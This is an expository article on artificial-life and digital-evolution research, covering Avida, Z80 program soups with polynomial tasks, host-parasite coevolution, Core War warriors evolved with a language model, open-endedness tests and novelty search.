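In Lenski's experiment, the chance that a given instruction changed into one particular other instruction was 0.0025/25 = 0.0001 per copy. If the first mutation halves fitness (s = 0.5), a population of 3,600 should produce a particular pair of mutations about 3,600 × 0.0001² / 0.5 = 0.000072 times per generation, or once in about 14,000 generations, which is slightly less than the length of a run. Reducing the mutation rate by a factor of a thousand would make the pair a million times rarer.

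In *On the Beneficial Effects of Deleterious Mutations* (2010), Arthur Covert tested the importance of harmful mutations by preventing them. A modified version of Avida ran each mutated offspring on a separate test processor before it entered the population. If the mutation had lowered fitness, the system either undid it or replaced it with another. Replacement kept the number of mutations the same, so a lower mutation rate could not explain the result. The 50 populations in each treatment evolved for about 45,000 generations with all nine functions rewarded.

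Covert tried five versions of this treatment, including two that still allowed mutations with very small harmful effects. In all five, the populations ended with significantly lower fitness than those with normal mutation, but each version had at least one population that reached the same maximum fitness as those with normal mutation. Harmful mutations helped populations escape from poor solutions, although some populations escaped without them.

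*Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (Covert, Lenski and colleagues, 2013) found that this benefit shrank or disappeared when the mutation rate was much higher or lower, but persisted when programs could exchange genetic material. The dependence on mutation rate supports Barton and Zuidema's warning about applying the result to real organisms. Still, harmful mutations can also become useful outside Avida. *From Bad to Good* (Cowperthwaite, Bull and Meyers, 2006) found that, in a simulation of replicating RNA molecules, initially harmful mutations accumulated almost as fast as beneficial ones, and many of the harmful ones became advantageous as they spread.

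Intermediate forms also matter for traits other than EQU. The International Society for Artificial Life describes Avida experiments on phenotypic plasticity, the ability of one genotype to behave differently in different environments. The researchers killed organisms that had evolved certain intermediate forms, rather than withholding rewards. The effect on later evolution showed that those forms were important for evolving plasticity.

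### How large the rewards must be

By default, Avida doubles an organism's rate of reproduction for performing even the simplest logic function. Nelson and Sanford (2011) tested much smaller rewards in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*. No new logic functions evolved when the gain in fitness was about 7.5% or less, and only half evolved when it was about 20%. All of them evolved with the default rewards.

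Copying errors keep destroying functions that have already evolved. The first programs to perform the EQU function in Lenski's experiment needed a median of 28 instructions to do so. With an error rate of 0.25% per instruction, at least one of those 28 would change in 1 − 0.9975²⁸ = 6.8% of offspring. If every such change destroys EQU, programs with the function must reproduce at least 7.3% faster than those without it to maintain their share of the population (1.073 × 0.932 ≈ 1).

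This figure is close to Nelson and Sanford's threshold partly by luck, because simpler functions need fewer instructions and even the reduced mutation rate in their study, 0.5 per genome, was more than twice the rate for Lenski's ancestor. But the calculation explains why a reward can be too small to preserve a function. With more accurate copying, smaller rewards should be enough, although new functions would take longer to appear.

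## What happens when replication must evolve alongside set tasks?

Lenski's populations began with a program that could already copy itself, while the random soups had no set tasks. In July 2026, Cicala and colleagues at Google combined the two approaches. They filled a soup with random programs, so copying had to evolve from scratch, and rewarded any program that performed a set computation. The code for copying and the code for computing had to share 32 bytes.

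### How the tasks entered the soup

The soup held 524,288 programs in the machine code of the Z80 processor, arranged on a grid divided into 32 niches. Each niche held 128 by 128 programs and had its own polynomial for them to compute. Eighteen of the polynomials were linear, such as 2n, ten were quadratic, such as n² + n, and four were cubic, such as n³ + n² + n. The Z80 has no multiplication instruction, so a program has to compute n² by repeated addition.

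In each epoch, the system paired programs, usually with a neighbour, and tested one member of each pair. The tested program ran alone on three different inputs between 0 and 15, for up to 512 steps each. It passed if all three answers were right. (Answers wrap around at 256, because the output register holds only one byte.) A program that failed went on to interact with its partner with probability 0.3. One that passed did so with probability

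p = 1 − C × k / 512

Here k is the average number of steps the program ran in the test, and C, normally 0.3, sets the penalty for running time. A program that used 256 steps would have p = 1 − 0.3 × 256/512 = 0.85. One that gave the right answers but never halted would use all 512 steps and have p = 0.7.

The interaction worked as in the BFF soup, starting from the tested program's first byte. Passing the test only raised a program's chance of running beside its partner. If the program could not copy itself, right answers produced no offspring, and they did not stop a neighbour from overwriting it on the neighbour's turn. A good copier that failed every test could still reproduce at the lower rate. As in Avida, the task reward supplemented implicit selection, but it was much smaller. A right answer made interaction at most 3.3 times as likely, whereas EQU in Avida multiplied a program's energy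 by 32.

Copying and correct answers both evolved reliably from random bytes within a million epochs. Cicala and colleagues counted a task as solved once 10% of the programs in its niche gave the right answer for all 16 inputs, so up to 90% of the programs in a solved niche might still be unable to do the task.

### Two ways to copy 32 bytes

The simplest replicators copied themselves through the stack, an area of memory that starts at the far end of the joined tape, in the partner's half. Cicala and colleagues call them Load–Push replicators. In the standard example, the bytes 01 and C5 alternate along the whole tape. The processor reads 01 as an instruction to load the next two bytes, C5 and 01, into a register, then reads the following C5 as an instruction to push them onto the stack. Four bytes of code thus write two bytes of copy, and the pattern has to fill the tape, so any arithmetic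 would interrupt it.

The replicators that took over used LDIR, a single Z80 instruction that copies a whole block of memory. LDIR needs a source, a destination and a length. The system starts each program with usable values for the source and length in its registers, so a working replicator can use just four bytes, two to set the destination and two for LDIR itself. LDIR also copies the other 28 bytes, whatever they contain.

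This also makes the replicator more resistant to mutation. A random mutation has a one-in-eight chance of hitting one of its four working bytes, so about 34% of such replicators (0.875⁸) would still have all four intact after eight mutations.

One program that evolved to compute n + 1 shows how the free space was used. Its working part is nine bytes long. Six bytes copy all nine into the partner's half, and the other three add one to the input, put the result in the output register and halt.

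By contrast, better copying left less room for other functions in the fixed-length Avida programs that LaBar and colleagues studied. Only one of the 62 fast-copying hc-replicators evolved a rewarded function in all ten of its populations, compared with seven of the 12 fg-replicators. Whether selection for copying leaves room for other functions seems to depend on whether the language's best copying code is long or short.

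### How tasks changed the copying code

Block copying can replace Load–Push without any tasks, as Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had already found. To see what tasks added, Cicala and colleagues ran 100 soups with the tests and 100 without them. Block copying took over sooner in the soups with tests, even though programs there had fewer chances to copy. Programs that failed a test interacted only 30% of the time, while programs in the soups without tests always interacted.

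LDIR copies so well that it would probably win anyway, which makes it hard to see how much the room for arithmetic matters. The researchers therefore disabled all the block-copy instructions except LDD, which copies one byte at a time and needs a loop around it. The replicator they built from LDD takes 11 bytes, so about a third of random mutations hit its working code. Replacement was so slow that they extended the runs to ten million epochs, and without tasks it was still incomplete at the end. The tasks made more difference to whether the new replicator took over when it had less of an advantage as a copier.

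These results depend on searches for characteristic byte sequences, which would miss a replicator with a stray byte in the middle of its copying code. However, the totals closely matched the population size, so the searches cannot have missed many.

### Why single tasks were not enough

A program usually interacted with one of its four nearest neighbours, but in 5% of cases the system drew the partner from the whole population. Without this exchange, niches solved nothing beyond first-order polynomials. At a rate of 50%, the soup also solved significantly fewer tasks than at 5%. Nearly half of a program's partners would then have come from niches with other tasks, so programs suited to other polynomials probably kept overwriting the local ones.

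Isolated niches might have failed only because they were small, with 16,384 programs each. Cicala and colleagues tested this by giving a whole population of 524,288 programs a single task, and they repeated the test for every task. These populations solved at most 15 of the 32 tasks, all among the simplest, while the connected niches solved far more with one thirty-second as many programs per task. This experiment is the closest counterpart to Lenski's populations rewarded only for EQU, and its result for the harder functions was similar.

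The researchers also tried to make the single tasks easier by rewarding answers that were nearly right. Leaving aside the time penalty, the probability of interacting became

p = 1 − 0.7 × d

where d is the average distance from the right answer, divided by the largest possible distance, 128. This made no significant difference, either in the single-task populations or in the connected niches.

The formula may be part of the problem. A random answer is on average 64 away from the right one, so d = 0.5 and p = 0.65. Under the pass-or-fail rule, a wrong answer gave p = 0.3. The graded reward therefore reduced the advantage of a right answer over a random one from about 3.3 times to about 1.5 times. Rewarding near misses may still help if the reward for an exactly right answer stays as large as before.

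### An order that nobody designed

If simpler tasks supply stepping stones, the order in which a population meets them should matter. Cicala and colleagues labelled each program with the last solved niche to contribute material to its lineage, and found that solutions to a given task tended to follow from particular easier ones. They then used a common path from these genealogies as a training sequence. All niches had the same polynomial as their task, and the whole population moved to the next polynomial once at least one program had solved the current one.

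The sequence taken from the genealogies was 2n, n² + n, 2n² + n, n³ + n² + n and n³ + n² + n + 3. It did markedly better on quadratic and cubic tasks than a more obvious sequence that began with n, n² and n³. The evolved programs suggest this is because n² can be harder to compute than n² + n, even though it looks simpler. A loop that adds n to a total n + 1 times gives n² + n directly. One program that computed n² ran the same loop and then needed an extra instruction to subtract n. In Lenski's experiment, a lineage also unexpectedly reached EQU without ever performing XOR, the apparent last step towards it.

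This experiment matters because the labels alone are weak evidence. As the researchers acknowledge, a lineage can pick up a label from a solved niche and later solve its own task with code that came from elsewhere. The extracted sequence performed better, which shows that its order was useful regardless of which pieces of code were passed on.

Cicala and colleagues call the result an "emergent curriculum". The description is fair, because nobody chose the order or told programs where to move. But the designers chose all 32 polynomials, more than half of which were easy. As in Avida, the programs evolved their own route through steps that the designers had provided.

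### Does it help if copying is built in?

Cicala and colleagues also ran a version in which copying did not have to evolve. When two programs interacted, the system replaced the partner with an exact copy of the tested program. It also discarded any changes a program made to its own code during the test. The table compares 2,000 runs of each version after a million epochs.

| Type of task | Number of tasks | Runs that solved a task, copying evolved | Runs that solved a task, copying built in |
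|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 18 | large majority | large majority |
| Quadratic | 10 | about 50–60% | more than 96% on average |
| Cubic | 4 | 3.8–7.0% | 21.0–30.8% |

The hard tasks were much harder to evolve when programs also had to evolve copying. With built-in copying, a program had all 32 bytes for arithmetic, and its offspring differed from it only through random mutation. The comparison does not show which of these advantages mattered more. Running evolved copying with a few extra bytes of tape would help to separate their effects.

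Evolved copying led to more varied routes. With built-in copying, a given task usually had the same parent niche from run to run, but with evolved copying the parent niche varied more. A faulty copying routine can scramble its offspring, so more frequent errors might have explained the difference. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison over a range of mutation rates, and ancestry was more varied with evolved copying at every rate. They do not claim that this variety helped the programs solve tasks, and the table suggests that it did not make up for the burden of copying.

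If the goal is only to evolve programs that compute polynomials, it is better to build the copying in, because implicit selection for copying used space and time that could have gone into the tasks. Implicit selection did produce more varied histories, which might matter in a longer run or a richer world, but this has not been tested.

### Programs that behaved differently in the test

The penalty for running time applied only during the test. Cicala and colleagues varied C from 0 to 0.7, with 100 runs at each of eight values. As C rose, programs used fewer steps in the test (correlation −0.61), mostly because they halted once they had the answer. The overall rate at which solutions emerged did not change.

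A minority of programs behaved differently in the test and in the interaction. The register that held the input during the test always held zero during an interaction. Since 15 of the 16 possible inputs were not zero, a program could use that register to distinguish the two. Some programs halted when the register held a non-zero number and kept running otherwise. This became more common as the penalty increased, though the correlation was only 0.21.

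Other lineages evolved to skip copying during the test. Copying there took 32 to 46 steps and had no lasting effect, because the system discarded the blank half of the tape that received the copy. At the usual setting, saving 46 steps raises a program's chance of interacting by only 0.3 × 46/512, or about 2.7 percentage points.

One program that computed n² did this by using the same bytes in two ways. Z80 instructions vary in length, so their meaning depends on where the processor starts reading. In most tests, the processor read the two bytes of LDIR as a memory address at the end of a longer instruction, so it copied nothing. When the register held zero, the program jumped into the middle of that longer instruction, where the processor read the same two bytes as LDIR and copied the program. This solver took an average of 26 steps in the test, compared with 55 for a program that computed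 2n but copied itself every time.

These programs still had to give correct answers, so they were still performing the task. But they saved time only where the penalty applied, so their running time in the test was a poor predictor of their running time in an interaction. They also show that a small extra pressure can make code more intricate without adding bytes.

### When programs can do without the reward

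A task reward may also have little effect if programs can reproduce well enough without it. Jha and colleagues tested this in a related soup of 16,384 Z80 programs, where both members of a pair ran at once. Each instruction used one unit of energy, and the program with more energy executed more often. Programs could earn energy by adding either a fixed number or their partner's input to their own input.

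The system gave free energy only to programs whose reserves had fallen below a threshold, for example 25% of the maximum. Raising this threshold made free energy available to more programs, and the share of programs that solved either sum fell significantly. Programs could still earn rewards for solving the sums, but they depended on them less.

Avida gives every program some energy, even if it performs no task. LaBar and colleagues suggest that if programs had to perform a simple task to reproduce, replicators would arise by chance even more rarely, but their task code might then help further functions evolve. Cicala and colleagues' soup had no such requirement either, since programs that failed every test still interacted 30% of the time. Varying that percentage would directly test the suggestion.

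Jha and colleagues also tested whether programs would solve a sum that benefited both partners when each could gain more by working alone. The table gives the energy each program earned, as multiples of the normal energy supply.

| This program solves | Partner solves its own sum | Partner solves the shared sum |
|---|---|---|
| Its own sum | 5 | 7 |
| The shared sum | 2 | 6 |

A program gains more from solving its own sum whatever its partner does, yet the populations mostly evolved to solve the shared one. This happened more often when programs interacted only with neighbours, which were more likely to be relatives. But success on the shared sum collapsed when programs had to find their own way to pass their inputs to each other. The sums require little more than one addition, so these experiments are better evidence about when programs take up a task than about how complex a task they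 can master.

### How much fits into 32 bytes?

The tape length limits how complex these programs can become, although the limit is less strict than it first appears. In a larger experiment with 64 niches, Cicala and colleagues found a 32-byte program that computed n⁶ + n² + n and also copied itself. Storing each power of n separately would have taken too much space. Instead, the program kept one running total, multiplied it by n five times and added 1 on two of those passes. For n = 2, the total goes through these values:

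2 → 4 → 8 → 17 → 35 → 70

The last value is correct, since 2⁶ + 2² + 2 = 70. This technique is called Horner's method. The program also used its own copied bytes as a list of jump addresses, so some bytes served as both instructions and data. When the researchers changed one byte by hand, the program computed a polynomial of degree 14 instead.

It is only one example, however, and it came from an environment that also rewarded simpler polynomials. All the tasks in these soups were closely related. A loop that adds n repeatedly is useful for every quadratic and cubic polynomial, so code from one niche had a good chance of being useful in another. Exchange between niches might help much less if their tasks had little code in common.

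## Can competition between organisms take the place of designed rewards?

In Lenski's populations and in the Z80 soups, people chose every task and set its reward. Competing organisms can also put selection pressure on each other. If prey evolve to run faster, predators must become faster to catch them, and the prey must then become faster still, so the speed each side needs rises without anyone setting it. Biologists call this an arms race.

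An arms race makes organisms more complex only if greater complexity helps them win. Guttenberg and Goldenfeld (2007), in *Cascade of Complexity in Evolving Predator-Prey Dynamics*, argue that complexity can keep growing if some advantage is available only to organisms more complex than their competitors, and if genetic changes extend complex structures as readily as simple ones. Without such an advantage, opponents may cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. The race also stops if one side dies out. Sometimes the simpler side wins, as in Tierra, where parasites dropped their own copying code and used their hosts' instead.

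### Hosts and parasites in Avida

Luis Zaman and colleagues tested the effect of adding parasites to Avida in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014). The hosts needed a resource that flowed into the world at a constant rate. A host could obtain it by performing any of the nine logic functions from Lenski's experiment, and the hardest function yielded no more of it than the easiest. A parasite could infect a host if both performed at least one of the same functions, even if their code for it was completely different. The parasite then took 80% of the host's processor time.

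Zaman's team evolved 50 host populations with parasites and 50 without, for about 8,000 generations, counted at the ancestral host's rate of reproduction. All the hosts and parasites descended from programs that could perform only NOT. The team scored each host by the fewest nand operations needed to perform its hardest function, which is 1 for NOT and 5 for EQU. They then averaged the scores over each population.

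EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. Average complexity also rose in the populations without parasites, but more slowly and much less. The researchers explain this rise as a passive trend of the kind Gould described, because the first hosts were already as simple as a host could be.

The populations without parasites also give some evidence of how much the increasing rewards contributed in Lenski's experiment, a question that experiment left open. EQU evolved in 23 of Lenski's 50 populations, but in none of the populations without parasites, where harder functions earned no extra reward. The comparison is not exact, because these hosts needed to perform only one function, whereas Lenski's programs earned a separate reward for each.

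### Why the hosts did not go round in circles

The infection rule does not protect complex functions more than simple ones. A parasite that performs only NOT cannot infect a host that performs only NAND, and vice versa, so hosts could in principle switch between these two functions forever. The first new function that hosts evolved was usually NAND, which is no more complex than NOT.

According to Zaman's team, the parasites kept their old functions, which stopped hosts from repeatedly returning to them. Many parasites could perform four or five functions, while most hosts performed only one. The researchers call this the parasites' "memory" of earlier hosts. If the parasites can perform the four simplest functions, the five safe ones left require 3, 3, 4, 4 and 5 nands, an average of 3.8, so a host that evolves one of them will probably become more complex. Selection favours hosts that are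 different, and they become more complex because simple functions tend to arise first by mutation and parasites then make those functions dangerous.

If simple functions still protect hosts from parasites, the same process reduces complexity. In runs that started with hosts and parasites that could perform only EQU, the hosts quickly escaped the parasites by evolving simpler functions. Their average complexity fell, then settled at about the level reached by populations that started from NOT.

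The researchers also varied how the parasites could respond to the hosts:

| Treatment | Parasites | Complexity of the hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Coevolution | evolve alongside the hosts | highest |
| Cured | removed halfway through | lower than with coevolution, higher than without parasites |
| Frozen | a fixed mixture from the middle of an earlier run | lower than with coevolution, higher than without parasites |
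| Replayed | a changing mixture recorded in an earlier run | lower than with coevolution, higher than without parasites |
| Challenge | one mutant parasite tested against one mutant host at a time | no different from evolution without parasites |
| No parasites | none | low |

The frozen and replayed parasites were diverse, but they could not adapt to the hosts they met. This suggests that much of the effect came from hosts and parasites adapting to each other. The replay result is harder to interpret because the hosts eliminated their parasites in 30 of those runs, compared with 12 of the coevolution runs. Some of the difference in complexity may be due to hosts evolving for longer without parasites. The frozen treatment is better evidence because the hosts eliminated the parasites in only three of its 49 runs.

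To test the memory explanation, the researchers kept only one host and one parasite at each step of the challenge treatment. But this also removed competition among hosts, and the treatment lasted at most 50 rounds, so it can't show that the loss of memory alone kept complexity low.

Coevolution also made hosts more likely to switch functions through a single mutation. The researchers tried every possible single-instruction substitution in the most common host genome from each population. Substitutions that replaced one function with another were more than ten times as common in hosts that had evolved with parasites. The difference was smaller but still significant when they compared hosts that performed the same functions. A host lineage that can switch functions in one mutation is more likely to survive when parasites evolve the ability to infect it.

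In this experiment, parasites replaced the graded rewards, but people still chose the nine functions and the infection rule. The list of functions also limited hosts to a maximum score of 5.

### When a longer attack always wins

Guttenberg and Goldenfeld built an advantage for complexity into their model, Foodchain. Its organisms live on a grid, and each tries to eat a random neighbour at each step. Each genome is a string of 2,048 letters. The letters A to D are for attack, a to d are for defence, and the other 44 upper- and lower-case letters do nothing. A predator succeeds if it has an unbroken run of attack letters that the prey cannot match with a corresponding run of defence letters. A prey whose longest defensive run has L letters can therefore never stop an attacking run of L + 1.

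The researchers measured complexity as the length of the longest run, separately for attack and defence. Point mutations, which replace one letter at random, make long runs difficult to maintain. The new letter has a 4/52, or 1/13, chance of being the right type. A run can break at any of its L positions, but a mutation can lengthen it only at the position just before it or just after it. Shortening is therefore

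(L × 12/13) / (2 × 1/13) = 6L

times as likely as lengthening. That is 60 times for a run of ten letters and 120 times for a run of twenty. The benefit of having one more letter than an opponent does not increase with L, so beyond some length selection can no longer make up for the damage.

Gene duplication partly avoids this problem by copying a random stretch of the genome to another place, where it may join an existing run. The chance that the edge of the copied stretch cuts through a run of L letters is about L/2048, or only 0.5% for ten letters. The longest defence grew with the logarithm of time with point mutations alone, and faster with duplication.

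Growth still levelled off, though larger populations and lower mutation rates raised the limit. Each increase in population helped less than the one before unless the mutation rate also fell. Guttenberg and Goldenfeld suggest that in small populations, mutations that shorten a run spread by chance too often for long runs to last. With high mutation rates and small populations, the longest defence had about 6.65 letters. Random genomes with the same proportion of defence letters would contain runs of about that length, so selection had made defence letters more common without arranging them into longer runs.

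Foodchain shows that competition can increase the number of parts that work together without a score that rewards length. But its designers wrote a rule that a longer attack always gets through, and each added letter does the same job as the rest. The model is better evidence about how large a structure competition can maintain than about whether competition produces new abilities.

### How can a test detect unending evolution?

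The hosts in Avida could run out of functions, and the runs in Foodchain stopped growing. In *A Classification of Long-Term Evolutionary Dynamics*, Bedau, Snyder and Packard (1998) proposed comparing such different systems by measuring how long evolutionary innovations last. They choose what counts as a component, such as a genotype, then count the time steps in which each component exists and call this count its activity.

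Suppose a population contains three genotypes with activity counts of 10, 40 and 150. Its diversity is 3, its total activity is 200 and its mean activity is about 67. Another statistic, new activity, includes only components that have recently lasted long enough to look useful. If those are the components with counts between 30 and 50, only the second genotype qualifies, and new activity is 40 divided by the diversity of 3, or about 13.

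A useless genotype can also survive for a long time by luck. Bedau and colleagues therefore run a "neutral shadow" beside the real system, a control without selection like the unselected runs in Polyworld. They set the range for new activity around the count that is equally likely in both runs, and subtract the shadow's activity from the real system's. They then sort systems into three classes:

| Class | Diversity | New activity | Mean activity | Example |
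|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No adaptive activity | bounded | zero | zero | neutral shadows |
| 2. Bounded activity | bounded | positive | bounded | some runs of Echo |
| 3. Unbounded activity | unbounded | positive | bounded | families in the fossil record |

Echo is John Holland's model of agents that fight, trade and mate. Its runs never reached class 3, which is unbounded evolutionary activity, and Bedau and colleagues suspected that no existing artificial system did. They analyzed the fossil record without a neutral shadow, a control model with no selection, because they assumed that a family's presence in the record was good evidence of its adaptive value. Recent fossils are also easier to find than old ones, which can exaggerate the growth in diversity.

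It is difficult to justify calling any system "unbounded", because the formal definition requires a statistic to keep growing at least in proportion to time as time goes to infinity, and no finite run can prove that. The researchers also point out that someone has to choose the components beforehand, so the statistics may not directly record an entirely new kind of component.

### Does Geb pass?

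Channon, in *Unbounded Evolutionary Dynamics in a System of Agents*, claimed that his system, Geb, was the first artificial system to pass. Geb has up to 400 agents on a 20-by-20 grid. Each agent's genome contains rules for growing a neural network, which receives its input from the networks of nearby agents. An agent can turn left or right, move forward, reproduce with the agent in front of it or kill that agent. There is no fitness score or food, so selection comes entirely from what agents do to one another.

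The first successful species in every run turned in circles while trying to kill and reproduce. Its members used signals from one another to keep moving. Other agents then evolved to turn towards these circling agents and hold their direction while attacking. Later species seemed to behave differently again, but Channon could not work out how most of their networks functioned.

In a typical run of six million time steps, diversity remained bounded while mean activity kept rising. Channon treated this as another form of unbounded evolution, which Bedau and colleagues had mentioned in a footnote but never observed. His components were parts of the genetic rules that affected an agent's development.

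He then criticized the test himself. The shadow evolves separately, so after a long time its genomes may have little in common with the real ones, and it no longer shows what random selection would do to the real population. The mean is also a poor statistic when diversity is bounded. If there are never more than 50 components and one survives forever, that component makes the mean rise without limit, even if all the others soon disappear.

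Channon's revised test copies the real population into the shadow every 1,000 time steps. A component gains activity only if it survives in the real run and disappears from the shadow, and it loses activity if the reverse happens. He also added the median to the statistics. Geb passed again in a typical run, although three of the 20 runs effectively died out and two others stagnated when the only remaining species stopped reproducing. Channon attributes these failures to the small populations. He reports that Stout and Spector tried to pass the revised test with simple, unlifelike systems and failed, which is some evidence that such systems can't easily pass it.

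The test measures whether useful components keep appearing and lasting, but new components may be no more complex than the ones they replace, so passing it does not show that organisms are becoming more complex. Each agent in these experiments could have at most 20 neurons.

In *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, Channon (2019) found that the complexity of the most complex individual approached a limit when he increased only the size of the world or only the maximum number of neurons. When he increased both, he found no limit in runs that took years, but complexity grew only logarithmically. Each doubling of both population and neurons adds the same fixed amount of complexity, so ten such increases require about 1,000 times as many of each. Competition in Geb may be able to increase complexity indefinitely, but the resources required would grow rapidly.

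Few other systems have come close to passing. In *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests*, de Pinho and Sinapayen (2026) claim only a partial pass, reporting that their Tree of Life Simulation can produce unbounded total activity when they use genes as the components.

### Digital Red Queen

More recently, in *Digital Red Queen*, Kumar, Bahlous-Boldi and colleagues (2026) evolved programs for Core War, the game in which programs can overwrite each other's code. The title refers to the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place. The programs, known as warriors, share a circular memory of 8,000 addresses. The aim is for a warrior to survive while making its opponents execute instructions that stop them.

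Digital Red Queen has an explicit objective, but the opponents determine what a warrior must do to score well. A battle between N warriors distributes N points evenly over time, and the warriors still alive at each step share the points for that step. If one of two warriors stops halfway, it gets 0.5 points and the survivor gets 1.5. In each round, the system evolves a new warrior against the champions of earlier rounds. The language model GPT-4.1 mini writes new programs and modifies existing ones, with instructions to improve them.

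The researchers first ran single rounds, evolving a separate warrior against each of 294 human-written ones. Together, the evolved warriors beat or tied 283 of the 294, or 96.3%. But on average each one beat or tied only 27.9%, so most had specialized in the opponent they evolved against.

They then ran 96 experiments with many rounds, each starting from a different human-written warrior. As the rounds went on, new warriors beat or tied with a larger share of 317 human-written programs, a measure the researchers call generality. One warrior, chosen as an example, reached 84.5%. Warriors from separate runs also became more alike in how they performed against each human-written opponent, but their source code remained as varied as before. This convergence was weak, and the researchers could detect it only by combining many runs.

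Facing old opponents also reduced cycling in Digital Red Queen. Kumar and colleagues counted sets of three warriors in which A beat B, B beat C and C beat A, and found 77% fewer when each new warrior faced up to ten earlier champions than when it faced only the latest one. They designed the system to include earlier champions, whereas the parasites in Avida evolved the ability to infect earlier kinds of host.

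### Is a more general program more complex?

A warrior that beats more opponents might need more working parts, but it might also use one simple strategy that is hard to defend against. Kumar and colleagues did not measure how many instructions their warriors needed, and the rules limited warriors to 100. They found that the best warriors tended to run many processes at once, which helps because an opponent has to stop every one of them. A short loop might be enough to create many processes, so this result does not show whether the best warriors needed more working parts.

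The published results show that competition against a growing set of opponents made programs more robust, which is useful but different from making them functionally more complex. Measuring functional complexity in champions from early and late rounds would show whether it rose along with generality.

It is also hard to tell how much the language model contributed. Programs it wrote without evolution beat only 1.7% of the human-written warriors on average, so it began with little skill at the game. A set of eight such programs together beat 22.1%, compared with 89.1% for the evolved set. But evolution had 1,000 attempts for each opponent, so some of its advantage may have come from more attempts.

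The language model still contained a lot of knowledge about programming, and the researchers gave it a manual for the game's language with example programs. Most random changes to a program break it, but a language model can propose a sensible change to several instructions at once. Kumar and colleagues say their method could use random mutations instead, but they don't report a run that did. Earlier researchers evolved warriors without language models. Some of these warriors were among the best in a version of the game with a very small memory, but most of the methods did not scale well to the full game.

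Some of the convergence might also come from the model, since the same one wrote the programs in every run. The source code remained varied, which suggests that the model wasn't just repeating one program, but it could still have tended to produce similar strategies in different code. Repeating the experiment with random mutation, or with several unrelated models, would help separate the effect of competition from that of the model.

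### Competition in a digital Petri dish

Competition can also become uninteresting without outside intervention. *Evolving Many Worlds* (Berdica, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) studied grids on which several small neural networks compete for territory. Each network changes the cells around it and continually adjusts its own parameters to occupy more space. Without carefully chosen settings, the worlds often froze, turned into noise or came under the control of a single network.

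The researchers therefore added a second level of selection. They ran 30 worlds at once and scored each one on how much its behaviour differed from that of past worlds and how different it looked from the other current worlds. At regular intervals, they replaced the lowest-scoring quarter with altered copies of high-scoring worlds. The worlds developed moving clusters, spirals and patterns that sent out copies of themselves. The scoring did not target these particular forms, but it did explicitly reward novelty and variety.

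Berdica and colleagues measured the complexity of the patterns as

effective complexity = H × (1 − Z)

Here H is the entropy of the grid on a scale from 0 to 1, and Z is its compressed size divided by its original size. A uniform grid scores zero because H is zero, and pure noise scores about zero because it can't be compressed, which makes Z close to 1. A grid with H = 0.8 that compresses to three-quarters of its original size scores 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.2. The evolved worlds with seven networks averaged 0.21, with a spread of 0.05. The score measures how the patterns look, not how many parts a network needs to survive. It stayed roughly level during the experiment while new patterns continued to appear.

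## Why can rewarding a goal stop evolution from reaching it?

Berdica and colleagues scored their worlds on novelty and variety without specifying a target pattern. In *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, Lehman and Stanley (2008) had already argued that rewarding progress towards a goal can prevent a search from reaching it, and proposed rewarding new behaviour instead.

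Rewarding a goal can stop evolution from reaching it when the objective is deceptive, meaning that higher scores lead search away from the goal. Suppose that a robot starts at the point (0, 0) in a maze and the exit is at (0, 10). One corridor runs straight towards the exit but ends in a wall at (0, 8). The only real route goes 6 units east, 10 north and 6 back west. If robots score higher the closer they finish to the exit, a robot in the dead end scores well because it is only 2 units away. A robot that completes the first stretch of the real route finishes at (6, 0), about 11.7 units from the exit, and scores worse than one that never moved. Even at (6, 10), with one straight corridor left, it is 6 units away. A mutant on the real route beats the robots in the dead end only after covering more than 20 of the 22 units, so selection removes nearly all the robots whose descendants might have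 got out.

Deception is different from a lack of guidance. The Avida populations rewarded only for EQU received no signal until a program could perform it, whereas the robots in this maze receive a misleading signal at every step. Deception also differs from loophole exploitation, in which a population scores well in a way the designer did not intend.

### How novelty search works

Novelty search ignores the exit and works as follows:

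1. The designer decides how to describe a behaviour as a point. For the maze, this is the robot's final position.
2. The system runs each robot and records its point.
3. It gives the robot a novelty score, which is the average distance from its point to the k nearest points among the current population and an archive of earlier robots.
4. If the score is above a threshold, the robot's point enters the archive permanently.
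5. The robots with the highest novelty scores become parents, and the system mutates their offspring.
6. The system checks whether any robot has reached the exit, but only to know when to stop.

As a formula, the novelty of behaviour x is

ρ(x) = (1/k) × Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where μ₁ to μₖ are its k nearest neighbours. In their maze experiments, Lehman and Stanley used the square of the ordinary distance for dist.

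Suppose k = 3 and earlier robots finished at (0, 0), (0, 6), (0, 7) and (0, 8). A new robot stops halfway along the eastern corridor, at (3, 0). Its squared distances from the earlier robots are 9, 45, 58 and 73, so its novelty is (9 + 45 + 58)/3, or about 37.3. Another new robot drives into the dead end and stops at (0, 8). Its three smallest squared distances are 0, 1 and 4, so its novelty is about 1.7. Selection now favours the robot in the eastern corridor, although it finished more than 10 units from the exit. Once several robots have stopped there, that place is no longer novel, and the highest scores go to robots that get further. The archive makes the population less likely to return to places it has already visited.

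### Two mazes and a walking robot

Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, tested novelty search on a simulated robot in two mazes. A neural network steered the robot using six sensors for nearby walls and four that indicated the direction of the exit. The evolutionary algorithm, NEAT, began with small networks and added neurons and connections by mutation. Both mazes had dead ends near the exit, and in the harder one the robot had to pass through areas much further from the exit before reaching it.

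The researchers compared selection for novelty, selection for closeness to the exit and random selection. They ran each method 40 times on each maze and kept all other settings the same. A run ended after 250,000 tests if no robot had succeeded.

| Selection for | Medium maze, runs solved | Average tests needed | Average connections in the solution | Hard maze, runs solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
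| Novelty | 40 of 40 | 18,274 | 24.6 | 39 of 40 |
| Closeness to the exit | 40 of 40 | 56,334 | 66.7 | 3 of 40 |
| Nothing (random) | 21 of 40 | not reported | not reported | 4 of 40 |

Rewarding closeness to the exit helped evolution solve the medium maze, though slowly. On the hard maze, it did no better than the control runs, which chose parents at random.

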